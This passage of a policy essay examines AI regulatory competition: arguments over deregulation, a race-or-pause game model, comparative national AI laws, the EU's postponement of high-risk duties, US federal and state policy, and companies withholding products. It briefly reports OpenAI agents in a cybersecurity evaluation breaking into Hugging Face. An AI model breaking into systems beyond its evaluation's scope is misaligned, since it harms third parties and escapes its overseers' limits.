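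The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, sees American firms as the main victims. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, or a year's work for 355 engineers, on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. That law regulates competition on large digital platforms, so the figure is weak evidence of the burden of AI rules. ITIF also notes that American companies have paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines while providing only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. Import share is a poor basis for comparison here, because a few American companies hold a great deal of personal data.

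ITIF argues more broadly that these costs help China, whose companies it says face "no comparable burden at home". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri notes that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that the required security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months.

### Deregulation as a security policy

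Abiri mainly argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance added that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. The following month, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about a patchwork of state laws. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

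Even someone who thinks AI is dangerous can hold the best version of this view. If China will build powerful systems whatever the United States does, American restraint doesn't prevent the danger and leaves Americans with weaker technology to face it. The invented example has the same structure when s = 0.2, since a country that stays strict while its rival loosens does worse than one that loosens too.

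Abiri replies that the policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold: deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning adds more security than rushing removes.

Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. Abiri argues that methods spread quickly through openly released models and researchers who change jobs, while gains in efficiency let rivals match the leaders with fewer resources. He concludes that competitors catch up within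 months.

On these figures the American lead had become small by early 2025 but had not disappeared. Abiri accepts that giving up oversight might be rational if even a year's lead were decisive, for example by allowing a breakthrough in defence. A small gap can also make governments more anxious about delay, because a rival only months behind could overtake them during a single long review.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers. He reports that Britain's financial sandbox cut approval times by 40 percent, and that the typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These figures compare slow regulators with faster ones, so they do not show that developers move faster with regulation than without it. He also presents a survey about investment in digital assets as early evidence on AI regulation. His example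 of ERNIE Bot suggests that a review can delay a product by six months, which is a long time if leads are as brief as he says. He concedes that poorly designed rules can do real damage, and cites the burden that American banking reform placed on small banks.

Abiri's argument about security is the most important of the three, because it would matter even if rules did slow developers. He expects weaker oversight to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave people with AI systems they cannot control. If rivals catch up within months, they have the same dangerous capabilities, and the leader has given up the safeguards that might have contained them. This is a good reason to keep rules that prevent theft or misuse of powerful models, but a weaker reason to keep every AI rule, since many have nothing to do with national security.

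### When self-interest favours a pause

If both sides fear losing control of AI, they may have selfish reasons to stop racing. In the invented example, where a fifth of the total harm falls at home (s = 0.2), staying strict becomes the better choice once the total exceeds 15, because the harm at home then exceeds 3.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing improves a state's chance of winning. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure loosely based on expert surveys,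 while a winner that paused has no chance of losing control.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed (0.1 on the model's scale). The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, each state does best to race, whatever the other does. Above about 8.9, each does best to pause, whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to do the same as its rival, so the result depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up.

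A moratorium therefore does not require altruism if governments think losing control would be bad enough. But the model makes a pause look better than it might be in practice. It assumes that pausing removes all the risk and that one of the states still reaches superintelligence eventually, so the "moratorium" is a safe delay. It also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it takes, which leaves out the situation Vance and the companies describe, in which oversight causes long delays and prevents little harm.

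Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor making one decision, and that being unable to verify compliance could block an agreement that both sides want. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025, so a single election can reverse the trend they rely on.

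## Have AI rules spread, diverged or weakened?

Supporters and critics of regulatory competition disagree about whether AI rules spread from one country to others, whether governments loosen their rules because rivals do, and whether companies move or withhold products when rules tighten. The evidence on all three is recent. Most binding AI laws outside China took effect after 2024, and the largest part of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet.

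### Shared strategies and different laws

The agreement on principles that Smuha saw in 2019 and 2020 has carried over into national plans. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found that 95 countries had published an AI strategy by the end of 2025. They recorded which goals, methods and principles appeared in 74 strategies available in English. Support for national research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59, while human rights are a goal in only 23. Fewer than 30 encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation.

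This is mostly agreement about vocabulary. The coding method counts a strategy that mentions ethics briefly the same as one built around it. The totals are also a poor guide to change over time, because 18 of the 74 strategies date from 2019. Faveri and Bhasin think early movers such as Canada, China and Finland shaped the language others adopted, but they did not test causes. National strategies in Africa follow the African Union's most closely, perhaps because many of its members have few people to write their own AI policy. If so, some of the convergence comes from a shortage of staff more than from competition or learning.

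Laws are a better test, because they bind someone. The table compares the EU's AI Act with five other national regimes and one bill.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Bans on some uses, controls on high-risk systems, rules for general-purpose models | Up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
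| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Risk management for "high-impact" AI, labels on generated content, safety measures for the largest models | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | Duties that rise with risk, labels on generated content | Left largely to government decrees |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Bans on some uses, such as social scoring, and labels on generated content | Modest administrative fines |
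| Japan | Fully in force since September 2025 | Cooperation with government policy; officials can investigate and advise | None |
| China | Separate binding rules, including rules for generative AI since August 2023 | Security assessments for public chatbots, content controls, labels | Sanctions under cybersecurity and data laws, including suspension of a service |
| Brazil | Bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Duties that rise with risk, rights for people affected by AI decisions | Up to 50 million reais or 2 percent of turnover |

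South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan sort AI by risk, as the EU does, and Brazil's Senate has backed the same approach. The EU's penalties have spread much less. A large developer that ignores South Korea's law risks a fine of about $20,000, but it could owe the EU billions for ignoring the AI Act. Japan passed its AI law after the EU had finished the Act, and included no penalties.

Even where other countries' AI rules resemble the EU's, the EU may not be the cause. China required labels on some synthetic content from January 2023, more than three years before the EU's labelling duty began, so China may have influenced labelling rules in South Korea or Vietnam as much as the EU did.

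### Whether companies apply EU rules abroad

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread through both companies' products and other governments' laws. They thought the effect on products was especially likely at large American technology companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk.

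The forecast about laws has come partly true, if laws with risk categories like Europe's but without its fines are counted. The forecast about high-risk products is still untested, because the duties on those products do not apply yet, even in Europe.

For now, researchers have to look at indirect signs. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tracks the privacy documents of 11 developers in five countries up to August 2025. It covers 74 versions of the main policies and 3,463 annotated changes between them. Companies changed their policies mainly because of new products and regulators' actions, though they often took time to respond to regulators. Only the French company Mistral cited the AI Act.

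That finding is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because privacy policies are written mainly to comply with privacy law and a company can follow a statute without naming it. Tao and colleagues also found companies replacing references to specific laws with broader phrases. OpenAI's separate privacy policy for Europe is more telling. Separate policies are easy to produce, and they allow a company to promise Europeans something that it does not promise everyone else, as one would expect if the doubts about non-divisibility are right.

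The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives more support to the forecast. Companies can sign it to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. If a developer follows the code and tests a model for dangerous abilities, it has in effect tested the model for every country. But several signatories had already published their own safety frameworks, so they may have been doing what the code requires anyway.

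The high-risk rules will be a clearer test of Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction. A company that sells hiring software in Europe will have to document it, control its risks and make human oversight possible. They will have been right if, after December 2027, the company starts doing all this for customers in countries that require none of it, and wrong if it sells a documented version in Germany and an undocumented one in Texas.

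### Why the EU postponed its rules

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed the start date for standalone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

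A 16-month delay can have effects that last longer than 16 months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. The delay therefore gives companies more time to bring systems to market before the duties apply.

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, which are meant to tell companies how to comply, and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. The choice of which rules to delay supports this explanation. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission at first publicly refused any pause. The companies later got a shorter delay for high-risk systems, where the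 standards were missing, and none for general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, so a government yielding mainly to Washington would have been more likely to soften those first.

Some parts of the reform, however, are unrelated to the late standards. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, only to take measures that support it. The reform also narrows the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk class, and moves AI in machinery under separate product rules. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law keeps only the dates, so the duties will not start until December 2027 even if the standards are ready earlier.

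These changes fit a second explanation, that Europe feared falling behind. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the reform emphasized simplification and competitiveness, themes of Mario Draghi's report on the European economy. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and is disappointed that the EU mostly just gave itself more time. The reform stopped far short of what critics like her wanted, which anyone who sees a race to the bottom would have to explain.

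The same law also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such output. The law gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose developers also built the underlying model. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned, though the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that an authority can use these powers only once its member state has set it up.

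Late standards therefore best explain the delay, while competitive worry and lobbying best explain the smaller cuts that came with it. The record contains less evidence of American pressure. On the day in February 2025 when Vance attacked excessive regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. The Commission must have prepared its programme before he spoke, even though the timing looks suggestive.

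What the EU does in December 2027 should help to distinguish between these explanations. If the standards are ready and it postpones the duties again, it can no longer cite unfinished standards as the reason, and competition or lobbying will be the more likely cause. If it enforces the duties while the United States still has nothing comparable, that will be important evidence against a race to the bottom.

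### American policy turns back towards safety

The United States openly cites competition as a motive. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to find and undo policies adopted under the old order that hindered American leadership in AI.

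The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). In March 2026 the White House recommended a unified federal approach to Congress, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

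The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws remains unsettled. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is possible.

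Meanwhile the two most important state laws on advanced AI went ahead. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, days after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

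New York's law could serve as evidence for either side. Despite federal pressure, New York copied an earlier state's law and gained protection it had lacked. But it also gave up much of the penalty its own legislature had approved. The critics' idea of regulatory chill describes this better than a race to the bottom, because protection rose, but by less than it might have.

Federal policy followed a similar course in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. He had abandoned an earlier version in May, a decision that Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes to concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness. Tom's Hardware reports that the earlier version had allowed 90 days. This is the most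 direct evidence that rivalry has weakened an AI safeguard, since the fear of losing a race appears to have reduced the government's testing time by up to 60 days.

Yet the order moved policy towards more oversight. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, attributes this to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. China had not tightened its rules in a way that made the change easier for the United States. Officials seem to have decided that more of the harm would fall at home. In the invented example from the previous section, that is enough to make a government stricter whatever its rival does.

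It is unclear how strict the system is. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already wondered whether officials would use a voluntary review to extract concessions. Supporters of regulatory competition hope that governments will learn from each other's rules, but other governments cannot study a rule that has not been published.

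AI incidents that summer increased the pressure. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, Trump still called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A few days later, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The task force now in charge of the policy must reconcile a deeply divided Cabinet, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

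The states went further. In November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging, the Los Angeles Times reported, that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. It sued even though OpenAI is based in California and the state stands to lose most if the company leaves.

### Companies that threaten to leave

OpenAI had once made such a threat. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. It is unclear whether the threat influenced the Act. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that some changes OpenAI wanted had reached the Parliament's text, but the company had lobbied EU officials for lighter duties on general-purpose systems in 2022, before Altman's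 remark.

Withholding a product costs a company less than leaving a market, and companies have done it repeatedly. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after their American release. Europeans with a Mac could use them from the start, because the law's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This difference makes it fairly clear that the law, or Apple's reading of it, caused the delay. It also shows that a company can divide its market by device as well as by country.

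Meta paused its AI assistant's European launch in 2024, after the Irish privacy regulator asked it to delay training on users' posts, and launched a more limited version there in March 2025. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released the next month, affected European developers much more than consumers, because it denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the models directly but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on them.

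These cases concern privacy and competition law more than the AI Act, and nearly all ended in a late release. They fit the GovAI finding that delays in Europe were uncommon and had become rarer by 2026. Neither the cases nor the GovAI count can show what companies never built, or what they removed from products before releasing them in Europe.

There is even less research on relocation. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) found that investment in European technology ventures fell relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that half as many new ones were released. These results suggest that a strict law can reduce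 the supply of new products, but they don't show that companies moved. Moving would not have freed companies from the GDPR, because it also applies to companies outside the EU that serve people there.

To find out whether strict AI rules drive companies away, researchers would need to record where developers train models, employ researchers and keep their headquarters before and after a rule takes effect. They would also need to compare those developers with similar companies that the rule does not cover. For withheld products, GovAI's study already provides a baseline, because it covers a period before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. A lasting rise in European delays since then, without a matching rise in Britain, would suggest that the AI Act was the cause.

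### Agreements between governments

Governments have also kept trying to cooperate, which fits the prediction by Lancieri and his co-authors of fragmented rules with occasional agreements. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, but the United States has resisted it. Such a body could supply some of the shared evidence that Smuha found missing. If the United States stayed out, however, the body would know least about the most advanced models, because companies develop most of them there.

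Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so neither government has a text it can hold the other to.
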